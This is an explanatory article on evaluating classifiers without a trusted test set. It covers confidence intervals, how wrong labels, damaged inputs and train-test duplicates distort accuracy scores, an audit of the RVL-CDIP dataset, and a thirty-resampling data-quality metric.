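# Evaluating a classifier without a trusted test set: repeated random splits and averaging

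## What a test score estimates and what makes a test set trusted

A classifier is a program that sorts things into classes, such as messages into spam and not spam, or scans into healthy and diseased. Its builders want to know how often it will be right on new cases. They usually estimate this by holding back some of their labelled data and checking how often the classifier gets it right. This test is less trustworthy when the held-back examples come from the same collection as the training examples and that collection has wrong labels or damaged records, because the test then has them too. A common remedy is to split the data at random many times, train and test afresh on each split, and average the scores.

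### True accuracy and observed accuracy

*Supervised Classification* (Loog, 2017) begins with a machine that must tell apples from oranges. An engineer could write down what botanists know about the two fruits and compare each new fruit with that description. Alternatively, the engineer could measure some fruits, record the correct class of each, and let an algorithm learn a rule that predicts the class from the measurements. The measurements are the inputs, the recorded classes are the labels, and the examples used to learn the rule are the training set. Formally, a classifier is a function $C$ that assigns a class $C(x)$ to every possible input $x$, including inputs absent from the training set.

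True accuracy is the share of new examples on which the classifier gives the correct answer. If $y^*$ stands for the correct class of an example drawn at random from the classifier's future work, then

$$A = \Pr[C(x) = y^*].$$

We can't compute $A$ directly, because that would require every future example and its correct label, so we have to estimate it.

Scoring a classifier on its own training examples gives a poor estimate of its accuracy on new ones, because a program that had merely memorised the training examples would score 100% and might still fail on the next fruit. The builder therefore makes a train/test split, training the classifier on one part of the data and scoring it on the rest, the test set. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, gives two thirds for training and one third for testing as typical, with 80/20 among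 the other common choices and 90/10 for fairly large datasets. Examples kept for testing can't be used for training, so the tested classifier tends to be a little worse than one trained on all the data. But a tiny test set gives an erratic score, and with a single test example the score can only be 0 or 100%.

Observed accuracy is the share of test examples on which the classifier agrees with the recorded label, which may be wrong. If someone has recorded an apple as an orange, a classifier that answers "apple" is marked wrong, and one that repeats the mistake is marked right. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, make nearly the same distinction between "original accuracy" and "corrected accuracy", the second measured after human reviewers have corrected the labels they could. They call it a fallacy to treat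 test labels as correct merely because they come from the same distribution as the training labels. In ten widely used datasets, they estimated an average label error rate (the share of recorded labels that are wrong) of at least 3.3%. The estimates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of some 50 million sketches.

### The margin of error

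Suppose for the moment that every test label is right. The score still differs from the true accuracy, because another 200 test examples would have produced another score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes thinking of test questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population of questions, and of the score as an estimate of the average over that population. Each test example is then a toss of a weighted coin that lands "correct" with probability $A$, and the number of correct answers in $n$ tosses follows the binomial distribution. The standard error of the score, meaning the typical distance between the score and its long-run average, is approximately

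$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{A}(1-\hat{A})}{n}},$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the score itself. For 90% on 200 examples this gives $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 200} \approx 0.021$, or 2.1 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side yields the usual 95% confidence interval, here from 85.8% to 94.2%. Intervals built this way should contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole exercise. Because $n$ sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

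Calculating the standard error is quick and often settles whether a change in score is meaningful. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a text classifier on growing portions of a dataset and scored it on 1,065 held-out items. Going from three quarters of the training rows to all of them changed accuracy by 0.2 points. The standard error of one run was 1.0 point, so the change is not evidence that the extra rows affected accuracy.

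On small test sets the simple interval misbehaves. *Beyond Anatomy*, a 2026 paper on classifiers for autism, <br>

gives a case in point: 57 correct answers out of 60, or 95.0%. The simple formula puts the upper end of the interval at 100.5%, which is impossible. *Beyond Anatomy* uses the Wilson interval instead, an older formula that pulls the estimate slightly towards 50% and cannot leave the range from 0 to 100%, and arrives at 86.3% to 98.3%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured the problem by simulation. With 100 test questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and after a perfect score the interval shrinks to nothing, as if the matter were certain. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. For 180 correct out of 200 the Wilson interval runs from 85.1% to 93.4%, close enough to the simple one that the choice hardly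 matters.

The condition that the examples be independent is more serious. One of Miller's cases is MGSM, a school mathematics test in which 250 questions appear in several languages, for 2,500 items in all. Treating the items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but grouping them by question gave 1.62. Near copies in a test set have the same effect, because they raise $n$ without adding much information.

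### Bias and variance

An estimate can be wrong because of bias or variance. Suppose a bathroom scale reads 2 kg too heavy on average, and individual readings vary slightly around that average. The 2 kg is bias, and the variation is variance. Averaging thirty readings removes most of the variation but none of the 2 kg. The readings will also be close to one another, which makes the scale look more accurate than it is. To discover the bias, the owner needs an object whose weight is known independently of the scale.

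In Raschka's definitions, which are the standard ones, the bias of an estimate $\hat{A}$ is the gap between its long-run average and the truth, and its variance is the average squared distance from that long-run average:

$$\text{Bias} = E[\hat{A}] - A, \qquad \text{Variance} = E\big[(\hat{A} - E[\hat{A}])^2\big].$$

The average squared error of the estimate is the square of the bias plus the variance. The binomial standard error reflects only the variance, so a test set of a million examples with bad labels would give a very narrow confidence interval that might be centered on the wrong value.

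### The pool, its flaws and the trusted test set

The pool is the whole labelled dataset from which both training and test examples come. Jouseau, Salva and Samir (2023), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring Data Quality in Classification Applications*, observe that in practice test data is often a sample of the dataset under study, and therefore of the same quality. They contrast this with "trusted test data". From here on, a trusted test set is one whose labels and inputs someone has checked independently of the pool's labelling process.

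Holding examples out of training does not make them trusted. In Khan and Misri's data, a language model wrote messages to fit a given answer, a second pass answered each message without seeing that answer, and only messages on which the two agreed were kept. These were then split between the training and held-out sets. The screening removes many mistakes, but not those that both passes make, which are as likely to appear in the held-out items as in the training rows. Detecting those takes an outside check, so Khan and Misri used a labeller from another model family, which disagreed with the recorded labels on 3.5% of the held-out items. That figure is a rate of disagreement, not an error rate, because this labeller also makes mistakes.

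Trust in a test set is also a matter of degree, because checking the labels doesn't remove every error. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged example they checked to five crowd workers, counting the label as wrong if fewer than three supported it. On average across the datasets, 51% of the flagged labels turned out to be wrong. Even corrections on which all five workers agreed were sometimes mistaken, and errors the algorithm didn't flag were left uncorrected.

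Wrong labels are the flaw that matters most in what follows, and they are not rare. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) lists label error rates of 18.51% for Food-101N, which contains food photographs, and 9.01% for one version of CIFAR-10N, which contains small images labeled by people. Another version of CIFAR-10N, with the same images, has an error rate of 40.21%.

Inputs can be faulty even when the labels are correct, as when a sensor drops a reading, a clerk types an extra zero, or a field is left empty. *When Data Quality Issues Collide* (2025), a study of 374 datasets for predicting software defects, found that data quality problems rarely occur alone. Even the least frequent problem, noise in the input values, occurred alongside others in over 93% of the datasets.

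If one copy of a duplicated example lands in the training set and another in the test set, the classifier can label the test copy correctly by memorising the training copy. This is leakage, the presence of test examples, or near copies of them, in the training data. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) audited the UCR archive, the standard collection of 128 datasets for classifying time series. In 17 of them, at least one test series was identical to a training series, and in the worst case this was true of 67 of 180 test series, or 37%. Another 24 datasets had a less obvious fault in how the split handled recordings from a shared source. One of these is meant to test whether a classifier can recognise hand movements in people who are not in the training data, yet recordings of all five participants appear in both the training and test sets. *Data Leakage in Visual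 Datasets* (2025) found images shared between the training and test sets of every dataset it examined.

A pool can be clean and still not represent the data the classifier will later see. All the training and test messages in Khan and Misri's study came from one generator, and they acknowledge that their accuracies don't measure performance on real traffic. Fixing this would require collecting test examples from the place where the classifier will be used, not just checking labels and inputs carefully. A test set can be trusted in the sense above even if its examples don't come from there.

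### Splitting more than once

A single split adds split noise to a score, which is the variation that comes only from how the pool happens to be divided in two. Raschka takes the Iris data, 150 flowers with 50 from each of three species, and sets 50 flowers aside at random. One draw put 12, 22 and 16 flowers from the three species in the test set, so the classifier trained on one mix of species and was tested on a rather different one. Stratified splitting prevents this imbalance by keeping the class proportions equal in both parts, but other chance differences remain, such as a test set with unusually easy examples.

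Cross-validation is the general name for splitting several times and averaging. In K-fold cross-validation the builder shuffles the pool, cuts it into $K$ equal parts, and tests on each part once after training on the others. Repeated random splitting draws a fresh random split every time, without regard to earlier ones. It also goes by the name of Monte Carlo cross-validation, and as Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, point out, its number of rounds is free: the builder can fix the size of the test set and then make as many splits as the computing budget allows. With ten examples, numbered 1 to 10 after shuffling, and two in each test set, five rounds might look like this:

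| Round | K-fold: test on | Random splits: test on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 8 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 8 |
| 3 | 5, 6 | 5, 10 |
| 4 | 7, 8 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | 9, 10 | 6, 8 |

In each round the other eight examples form the training set. K-fold tests every example exactly once. The random splits have tested example 8 three times and examples 4, 7 and 9 not at all, an unevenness that fades as the rounds add up. For either method the final score is the plain average over the $K$ rounds,

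$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{A}_k.$$

Each round trains a new classifier, so the average describes the learning procedure at a given training size rather than any single classifier. Training size affects the average somewhat. Raschka averaged accuracy over 50 random splits of the Iris data and got 95% when training on half the flowers and 96% when training on nine tenths. The rounds also share examples, which limits how much variance averaging can remove.

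### A running example

The later calculations use one invented case. The pool has 1,000 examples in two classes, and 100 of them are mislabeled. Each split uses 800 examples for training and 200 for testing. For simplicity, the classifier's true accuracy is 90% after every split, although in reality retraining would change it a little.

These numbers are ordinary. Eve and colleagues looked at the most used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, and found that more than half have fewer than 1,000 examples. A label error rate of 10% is high for a curated benchmark but close to the rates for QuickDraw and the more accurately labeled version of CIFAR-10N.

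On a trusted test set of 200 examples, this classifier would get 180 right on average, an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. A test set drawn from the pool contains 20 wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.8 across splits, so one split may have 15 and the next 25. Splitting the pool again doesn't change its total of 100 wrong labels, because any left out of the test set go into the training set.

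## How flaws in a dataset distort a score measured on part of it

Flaws in a pool can distort the score in either direction. Wrong labels can lower or raise it. Damaged inputs distort it only if the classifier will later work on cleaner or dirtier data, and duplicates usually make it too high.

### Wrong labels

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) shows eight pictures from a web-scraped collection of chihuahua photographs. Four of them are actually pictures of muffins. A classifier that identifies all eight pictures correctly agrees with only four of the recorded labels, so its observed accuracy is 50%.

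A classifier can agree with a recorded label in two ways. Either the label and the prediction are both right, or the label is wrong and the prediction is the same wrong class. If $\tilde{y}$ stands for the recorded label and $O$ for observed accuracy averaged over many test sets, then

$$O = \Pr[\tilde{y} = y^* \text{ and } C(x) = y^*] + \Pr[\tilde{y} \neq y^* \text{ and } C(x) = \tilde{y}].$$

True accuracy $A$ has the same first term, but its second term is the chance that the label is wrong and the prediction right, which the test counts as a mistake. Let $e$ be the label error rate, $r$ the share of mislabeled examples on which the classifier repeats the wrong label, and $t$ the share on which it gives the true class. Subtracting true accuracy from observed accuracy leaves

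$$O - A = e\,(r - t).$$

The score is therefore too high if the classifier predicts the wrong label more often than the true one on mislabeled examples, and too low if it predicts the true label more often. The distortion can't exceed $e$ in either direction. If 10% of labels are wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% could score anywhere from 80% to 100%.

If the errors are independent, the classifier is right on mislabeled examples as often as on any others, so $t = A$. With two classes, a wrong prediction on a mislabeled example has to match the wrong label, so $r = 1 - A$, and the rule becomes

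$$O = A(1-e) + (1-A)e.$$

In the running example, a typical test set of 200 has 180 correct labels and 20 wrong ones. The classifier is right on 162 of the 180 correctly labeled examples. It also gives the true class for 18 of the 20 mislabeled examples, which are scored as errors, and the wrong class for the other 2, which are scored as correct. Its measured accuracy is therefore 164 out of 200, or 82%, although its true accuracy is 90%.

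Someone who knew $e$ could recover the true accuracy with $A = (O - e)/(1 - 2e)$, which gives 90% for an observed 82% when $e$ is 10%. But the result depends heavily on $e$, and assuming that only 5% of the labels are wrong gives 85.6% instead. If the errors are independent, even a perfect classifier scores only $1 - e$ on average, or 90% when $e$ is 10%.

With more than two classes, a wrong prediction seldom happens to match the wrong label. If every wrong class is equally likely to be recorded, the formula that Toner and Storkey give for $c$ classes can be written as

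$$O = A(1-e) + (1-A)\frac{e}{c-1}.$$

With ten classes the running example would score 81.1%, so the number of classes hardly matters here. To check the formula, they gave 36% of the MNIST digits random wrong labels, trained a neural network on them, and measured its accuracy against both the noisy and the clean labels after each pass through the data. The measurements lay almost exactly on the predicted line. They found no such line for decision trees on a dataset where 42% of the labels had been switched between particular pairs of classes.

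Independent label errors can distort a score for a rare class much more than they distort overall accuracy. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that is right on 80% of positive cases and 80% of negative ones. If 100 of 1,000 people have a disease and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, the records list 180 people as ill, of whom 90 are healthy. The classifier flags 72 of the 90 who are ill and 18 of the 90 who are healthy, so it appears to find 50% of the patients when it finds 80%. Its measured overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 74%.

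### Errors that a classifier can learn

If the 100 wrong labels in the pool follow a pattern, as when a labeller has marked every newsletter as spam, a classifier can learn that pattern from the training set. In a test set of 200 with 20 wrong labels, a classifier that repeats every wrong label and is right on 95% of the rest agrees with all 20 wrong labels and 171 of the 180 right ones. It therefore scores 191 out of 200, or 95.5%, but its true accuracy is 85.5% because only 171 of its answers are correct.

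The correction for independent errors would turn this 95.5% into 106.9%, which is impossible. A score well above $1 - e$ on a test set large enough to rule out luck is therefore a sign that the classifier is reproducing wrong labels.

Experiments on training data suggest why the pattern of errors matters so much. Westermann, Šavelka and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Machine Learning in the Legal Domain*, trained a neural network to classify sentences from three legal datasets, replacing a growing share of the training labels and leaving the test labels unchanged. When they chose the wrong labels at random, performance dropped slightly at first but then stayed surprisingly stable until about 70% of the labels were wrong. When they always replaced a given label with the same other label, they saw serious losses at about 25%. Khan and Misri estimated a similar difference with only 3.5%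 of labels wrong. Random errors would lower their classifier's accuracy by 0.1 points, and swaps between easily confused answers would lower it by 1.3 points. Random errors have no pattern to learn, but a classifier can learn consistent errors as if they were part of the task.

Many real errors lie somewhere between these cases. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, a <br>

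2026 paper, is one of several that model this.

In that paper, the chance of a wrong label can depend on the input, since people are more likely to mislabel examples that are hard, ambiguous or degraded. Such examples tend to be hard for a classifier too, so $t$ is lower on them even if the classifier has learned no pattern. With two classes, the distortion is $e(1 - 2t)$. If the classifier in the running example were right on 60% of the mislabeled examples, its score would be 2 points too low instead of 8. At 50%, the score would be correct by coincidence.

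Khan and Misri saw some of this overlap. Where their outside labeller disagreed with the recorded answer, the classifier tended to disagree with it too. Counting a prediction as correct if it matched either the recorded answer or the outside labeller's raised accuracy from 86.9% to 88.0%, so the classifier had given the outside labeller's answer on about 12 of its roughly 140 apparent mistakes.

Foody notes that errors in the labels and the classifier are especially likely to coincide when both rest on the same phenomenon or process, and that a strong correlation between these errors makes accuracy look higher than it is. In one simulation, the classifier was right half the time and 30% of the reference labels were wrong. If all the wrong labels match the classifier's own mistakes, the rule above gives an observed accuracy of 80%.

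The 2021 survey by Northcutt and colleagues gave early evidence that real errors are mostly systematic. Of its ten datasets, MNIST had the lowest error rate and QuickDraw the highest. The other eight were the photograph collections CIFAR-100 (5.85%) and ImageNet (5.83%), Amazon product reviews (3.90%), IMDB film reviews (2.90%), Caltech-256 (1.54%), the sound clips of AudioSet (1.35%), newsgroup posts (1.09%) and CIFAR-10 (0.54%). These rates are probably too low, because the crowd workers saw only labels that an algorithm had flagged. When experts examined 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures, they found a problem with 16% of the labels, which would put the total for ImageNet near 20%. More than half of those problems were pictures that fitted two classes, so the rate of plain mistakes is lower than 20%.

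Northcutt and colleagues concluded from the human checks that most of the errors were systematic confusions between similar classes, such as labeling a tiger as a cheetah. They also found that large models repeated the wrong test labels more often than small ones, although none of the models had trained on the test images. The training labels probably contain the same confusions. They also raise the possibility that researchers had, over the years, chosen model designs that did well on these particular test labels.

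### Damaged inputs

A damaged input with a correct label is a fair test question if the classifier will face the same damage in use. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of intact records and 70% of damaged ones, and a fifth of the pool is damaged. It scores 90% on average. If a fifth of future records have the same damage, 90% is also its true accuracy. If someone repairs the faulty sensor, the true figure is 95%, and if the damage spreads to 40% of records it is 85%. With $d$ for the damaged share of the pool and $d'$ for the damaged share in use, the distortion is

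$$O - A = (d' - d)(A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{damaged}}).$$

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, discuss LayoutLMv2, a document classifier that relies partly on text that separate software reads from the scanned page. Its developers reported 95.3% accuracy using a commercial Microsoft program to read the text. In an earlier study, Larson and colleagues had run the same trained model on the same test pages with Tesseract, a free program, and got 88.7%. For someone using Tesseract, the published score would have been 6.6 points too high.

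A difference in format can matter even more. Some malware classifiers work on pictures of programs, in which each byte becomes a grey pixel and the pixels wrap into rows of a fixed width. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, trained classifiers on pictures of one width and tested them on another. Accuracy fell by 20.5 points on one collection and 33.1 on a second, although the programs were identical. If every picture in a pool has the same width, a test on part of that pool can't reveal this weakness.

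Contamination can also make the pool easier than the real task. RVL-CDIP, the collection in the document audit, consists of pages from tobacco litigation, and the parties stamped identification codes on about 92% of them. Pages with neighbouring codes tend to belong to the same category. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on features of the codes alone, and it was right 69% of the time, against about 6% for guessing. Erasing the codes from the test pages cut the accuracy of Donut, a published classifier, from 95.2% to 84.2%. Documents from elsewhere don't have these codes, so what Donut learned from them doesn't help there.

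### Duplicates

When leakage affects a share $\ell$ of the test set, the score mixes accuracy on new examples with accuracy on copied ones:

$$O = (1 - \ell)A_{\text{new}} + \ell A_{\text{copied}}.$$

A classifier that is right on 90% of new examples and on every copied one scores 93.5% if 35% of the test set leaks.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found near copies in the training set for about 3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 9% in CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, one standard network had an error rate of 26.1% on the whole test set and 2.9% on the images with copies. After they replaced the duplicates with new images, error rates rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100.

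Random splitting does not keep twins on the same side of the split. In the running example, if a test example has one twin in the pool, there is an 80% chance that the twin is in the training set, because 800 of the other 999 examples are there. If it has two twins, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 96%.

The usual precaution is to delete files with identical hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. This often fails in malware collections because two different files can produce the same image. Larson and Leach found that 14.9% of the test images in MalNet-Tiny were pixel-for-pixel copies of training images, even though its creators had taken this precaution. Across the ten malware collections they audited, leakage including near copies reached 50.6%. They then removed duplicates by comparing images and retrained classifiers on seven of the collections.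 Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five and did not change significantly on the other two. Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, which might have explained the drop, so they enlarged a training set by duplicating some of its images. This did not improve accuracy, which leaves the leaked test images as the cause.

*Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) reported a similar result for models that grade image captions. A model trained on a dataset with duplicated samples did slightly better everywhere than one trained without them, but the improvement was larger only on test samples that were also in its training set. This extra improvement remained when the researchers removed an equal amount of other training data.

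### The audit of RVL-CDIP

RVL-CDIP has all of these flaws, and Larson and Leach measured them separately and together in their October 2026 audit. The dataset has 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and resumes. The standard split puts 320,000 pages in the training set, 40,000 in a validation set for tuning, and 40,000 in the test set. The best published score is LayoutLLM's 98.8%, which makes the task look almost solved.

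The collection's creators never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own criteria. Seven volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages against them, and the project lead reviewed every label that a volunteer rejected or doubted. By these criteria, about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, though another team might draw some of the boundaries differently, especially between letters and memos. Roughly half of the mislabeled pages fitted none of the 16 categories, over a third belonged in a different one, and the rest fitted more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters. Of the letters that the reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos.

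If these errors were independent, even a perfect classifier would average only about 89.5%. To reach 98.8%, LayoutLLM must have matched nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels. Larson and Leach observed this matching of wrong labels directly in LayoutLMv3, another leading model. On the 1,166 test pages that the reviewers moved to another category, it gave the old label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one 15.7%. By the rule $e(r - t)$, those pages add 1.9 points to its score on the 36,446 test pages with a settled category.

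To identify duplicates, the team used software to find the ten most similar training pages for each test page, and accepted a pair only if both the images and the text matched closely enough. They counted two copies of a form with different entries as near-duplicates, since a page's category depends largely on its layout. By this definition, 35.2% of the test pages have a counterpart in the training set, with the share ranging from 2% for file folders to 82% for specifications. The true overall share is probably higher, because when checked against pairs judged by hand, the method made no false matches but missed about one duplicate in six.

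The validation set has almost the same overlap with the training set, 35.4%. If one unlucky split had caused the leakage, two separate held-out sets would be unlikely to have such similar overlaps. The duplicates are spread evenly through the collection because of how its creators assembled it, so a new random split would only scatter them across the sets again. Fixing the leakage requires finding the duplicates, then either deleting them or keeping each group on one side of the split.

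Larson and Leach then retrained 13 models. They corrected the labels in the training, validation and test sets, erased the identification codes, and left out test pages with a duplicate in the training set. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models, in percent, after each change alone and after all three.

| Model | Original data | Labels corrected | Codes erased | Duplicates left out | All three |
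|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image) | 89.3 | 92.8 | 88.5 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| DiT (image) | 92.8 | 95.9 | 92.2 | 90.4 | 94.3 |
| BERT (text) | 92.3 | 95.7 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 93.4 |
| LayoutLMv3 (image and text) | 94.8 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 93.0 | 96.5 |
| Linear classifier (word frequencies) | 88.9 | 93.4 | 88.8 | 84.7 | 90.3 |

With all three changes, the 13 models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than on the original data. Much of the gain comes from better classifiers, since correcting the test labels without retraining changed the scores by −0.2 to +2.2 points, and retraining on corrected labels added another 2.2 to 2.8. The corrected test set is also easier, because it omits 3,553 pages that the reviewers couldn't assign to a single category. The original scores were therefore not necessarily too low for the models as first trained.

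The wrong training labels did more harm than RVL-CDIP's own test set showed. The seven image models gained 10.0 to 15.7 points from training on corrected labels when tested on 1,002 documents from other sources, but none gained more than 4.0 points on the RVL-CDIP test set.

Leaving out duplicates lowered the scores of the retrained models by 1.8 to 4.2 points under the original labels. The remaining pages might have been harder, so Larson and Leach also tested models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP. The scores of five image models and one text model changed by −0.6 to +1.4 points, which suggests that the remaining pages were not inherently harder. The evidence from four large language models was less clear, with changes of −2.6 to +0.3 points.

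The flaws also affect one another. Wrong or doubtful labels are more common on test pages without a duplicate (13.1%) than on pages with one (9.4%), so part of the drop in score from leaving out duplicates was due to labels. Correcting the labels and retraining the models reduced that drop to between 0.9 and 3.1 points. The identification codes mostly helped models reproduce labels that the page itself didn't support. Erasing the codes from the test pages lowered the image models' scores by 11.6 to 18.3 points on the 3,553 pages without a settled category, but by only 2.2 to 3.6 points on the others.

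Because of these interactions, measuring each flaw separately and adding up the corrections cannot repair a published score. For LayoutLMv3, the three changes made separately add up to a gain of about half a point, but making them together raised accuracy by 1.7 points. For all 13 models, the sum fell 1.2 to 1.8 points short of the combined result.

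## The thirty-resampling procedure for data without a trusted test set

In December 2023 Jouseau and colleagues published a procedure that uses repeated random splits of unchecked data to measure the quality of the dataset rather than of a classifier. The user trains a range of classifiers on the dataset and converts their performance into a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). One round is enough if the user has a trusted test set; otherwise, the user repeats the work on 30 random splits ("resamplings" in the paper) and averages the results.

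The score has two parts because accuracy doesn't fall steadily as data get worse. When Jouseau and colleagues deleted values from the training part of Iris, mean accuracy stayed above 80% until 35% of the values were missing, then dropped to about 60% at 40%. Accuracy changes little while the data are good or once they are so damaged that the classifiers are nearly guessing, but it can drop steeply in between. Two datasets with the same accuracy may be at different distances from that drop, so one part measures accuracy and the other measures how much accuracy changes when the data get slightly worse.

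### Accuracy compared with guessing

Let $A_M$ be the average accuracy of 12 common classifiers, among them logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network, and let $c$ be the number of classes. Random guessing gives an accuracy of $1/c$. The quantity $q_1$ puts $A_M$ on a scale where 0 means perfect accuracy and 1 means guessing:

$$q_1 = 1 - \frac{cA_M - 1}{c - 1}.$$

If the classifiers do worse than guessing, $q_1$ stays at 1.

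Abalone, for example, is a dataset of shellfish measurements. The authors made it a two-class task, which is to predict whether a shell has more than eight rings, a sign of age. Mean accuracy is 0.84, so

$$q_1 = 1 - \frac{2 \times 0.84 - 1}{2 - 1} = 1 - 0.68 = 0.32.$$

With two classes, $q_1$ is twice the error rate. The rescaling matters more when there are many classes. Dry Beans has seven classes, each a variety of bean. Its mean accuracy is only 0.68, but guessing would give 0.14, and its $q_1$ of 0.36 is close to Abalone's.

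Every classification mistake raises this quantity, including mistakes that cleaning the data would not prevent. A perfectly accurate record of coin tosses would get the worst possible score, because nothing in it predicts the next toss. A high $q_1$ can therefore mean flawed data, a hard task, or both.

### Accuracy changed by added errors

To calculate $q_2$, the user makes three copies of the training data and damages 5% of each at random. One copy gets missing values, another gets outliers (values far outside the normal range), and the last gets partial duplicates, called "fuzzing" in the paper. A diagram in the 2024 conference slides by Jouseau and colleagues shows that errors are added only to the training data. The user then retrains the 12 classifiers on each copy and tests them on the same test examples as before.

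For each error type $e$, let $\Delta_e$ be the average absolute change in accuracy across the 12 classifiers. Changes of 5 percentage points or less count as zero. The others go into the sum

$$q_2 = \min\left(\frac{10}{3}\sum_{e:\ \Delta_e > 0.05} \Delta_e,\ 1\right).$$

*A New Metric for Measuring the Intrinsic Quality in Data Collected*, the three authors' later extension of the paper, includes figures that illustrate the formula. Adding missing values to one variant of Spambase, a dataset of emails, changed accuracy by 6.8 points, while adding outliers changed it by 2.3 and adding partial duplicates by 0.3. Only the 6.8-point change exceeds the threshold, so $q_2 = \frac{10}{3} \times 0.068 \approx 0.23$.

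The authors chose the factor of 10 because they consider a 10-point change in accuracy after so little damage a sign of bad data. But the formula averages over the three error types, so if only one of them changes accuracy by 10 points, $q_2$ is 0.33.

$\Delta_e$ uses absolute changes, so a gain in accuracy counts the same as a loss, and random variation from retraining can increase $\Delta_e$. The threshold filters out most of this variation on a large test set but less on a small one. Heart Disease has 297 usable records, which leaves about 60 for testing, so an average change of about three answers per classifier is enough to reach 5 points.

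### The procedure step by step

Without a trusted test set, the full procedure is as follows:

1. Split the pool at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train the 12 classifiers, test them, and calculate $q_1$.
3. Damage three copies of the training part, retrain and retest the classifiers on each, and calculate $q_2$.
4. Do this for 30 random splits, then average the 30 values of $q_1$ and, separately, the 30 values of $q_2$.
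5. Take the larger of the two averages as the final score, $q$.

This adds up to 1,440 trained classifiers, 48 for each split. In the later version, the calculation took nearly two and a half hours at most on a laptop for datasets of 20,000 examples, and the time grew roughly with the square of the dataset's size.

A weighted average of $q_1$ and $q_2$ was considered first, but it gave some datasets better scores as they got worse. Once the classifiers are guessing, $q_1$ is 1, but further damage can't lower their accuracy, so $q_2$ is 0. An equally weighted average would then be 0.5, a middling score for useless data. Taking the larger of the two values avoids this.

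They call a dataset good if $q$ is at most 0.3, medium if it is between 0.3 and 0.6, and bad above that. With two classes, a good rating requires a mean accuracy of at least 85%, and a mean accuracy below 70% always means a bad one. They chose these limits from the scores of Iris (0.11), Breast Cancer (0.20), Adult (0.50) and damaged versions of these three datasets. The table shows their results for five other datasets.

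| Dataset | Mean accuracy | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q$ | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.29 | good |
| Abalone | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.32 | medium |
| Dry Beans | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.36 | medium |
| Heart Disease | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.42 | medium |
| Statlog (credit risk) | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.48 | medium |

All five ratings would be the same if the authors had used $q_1$ alone.

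### Averaging a score that has a threshold

On a single split, $q_2$ is 0 if no error type changes accuracy by more than 5 points, and greater than $\frac{10}{3} \times 0.05 \approx 0.167$ if at least one does. The table's values for Abalone, Heart Disease and Statlog are between 0 and 0.167, which is possible only because each is an average over splits where at least one error type crossed the threshold and splits where none did.

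Abalone's average of 0.02 means that its 30 values add up to about 0.6. Each split that crossed the threshold contributed more than 0.167, so at most three splits did, or possibly four if the average was rounded down to 0.02. On all the others, $q_2$ was exactly 0. The low average is the paper's basis for saying that Abalone's accuracy "does not vary much" after small damage. That is a fair summary of most splits, but accuracy changed by more than 5 points on at least one.

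The same calculation for Heart Disease shows that at least 10 of its 30 splits had a $q_2$ of 0, while some of the others must have had a $q_2$ above 0.167. Someone who made only one split could have got either result. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that a single split can mislead, although the authors don't present it that way.

The order of the steps also affects $q_2$. The published procedure applies the threshold on each split and then averages the results. Suppose missing values change accuracy by 4 points on half the splits and by 6 on the other half, and the other errors have no effect. Half the splits then contribute 0 and the other half 0.20, for a $q_2$ of 0.10. Averaging first would give a change of 5 points, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so $q_2$ would be 0. The published $q_2$ therefore depends partly on how much the splits differ from one another, which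 is split noise rather than a property of the data.

### The experiment behind the thirty splits

The definitions of $q_1$ and $q_2$ assume a trusted test set, so Jouseau and colleagues needed to show that test data from a flawed pool could replace it. They used Iris, Breast Cancer and Adult, the 12 classifiers, and the same three types of error. First they damaged only the training data, in steps of 5 percentage points from 0 to 95%, and tested the classifiers on undamaged data. Then they damaged the whole pool by the same amounts before splitting it, so that the test data had the errors too. In both cases they plotted mean accuracy over 30 rounds against the amount of damage.

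The individual accuracies differed, but the authors judged that they stayed "in the same range" and that the curves fell in the same way. They concluded that averaging $q_1$ and $q_2$ over 30 resamplings is appropriate when no trusted test data exist.

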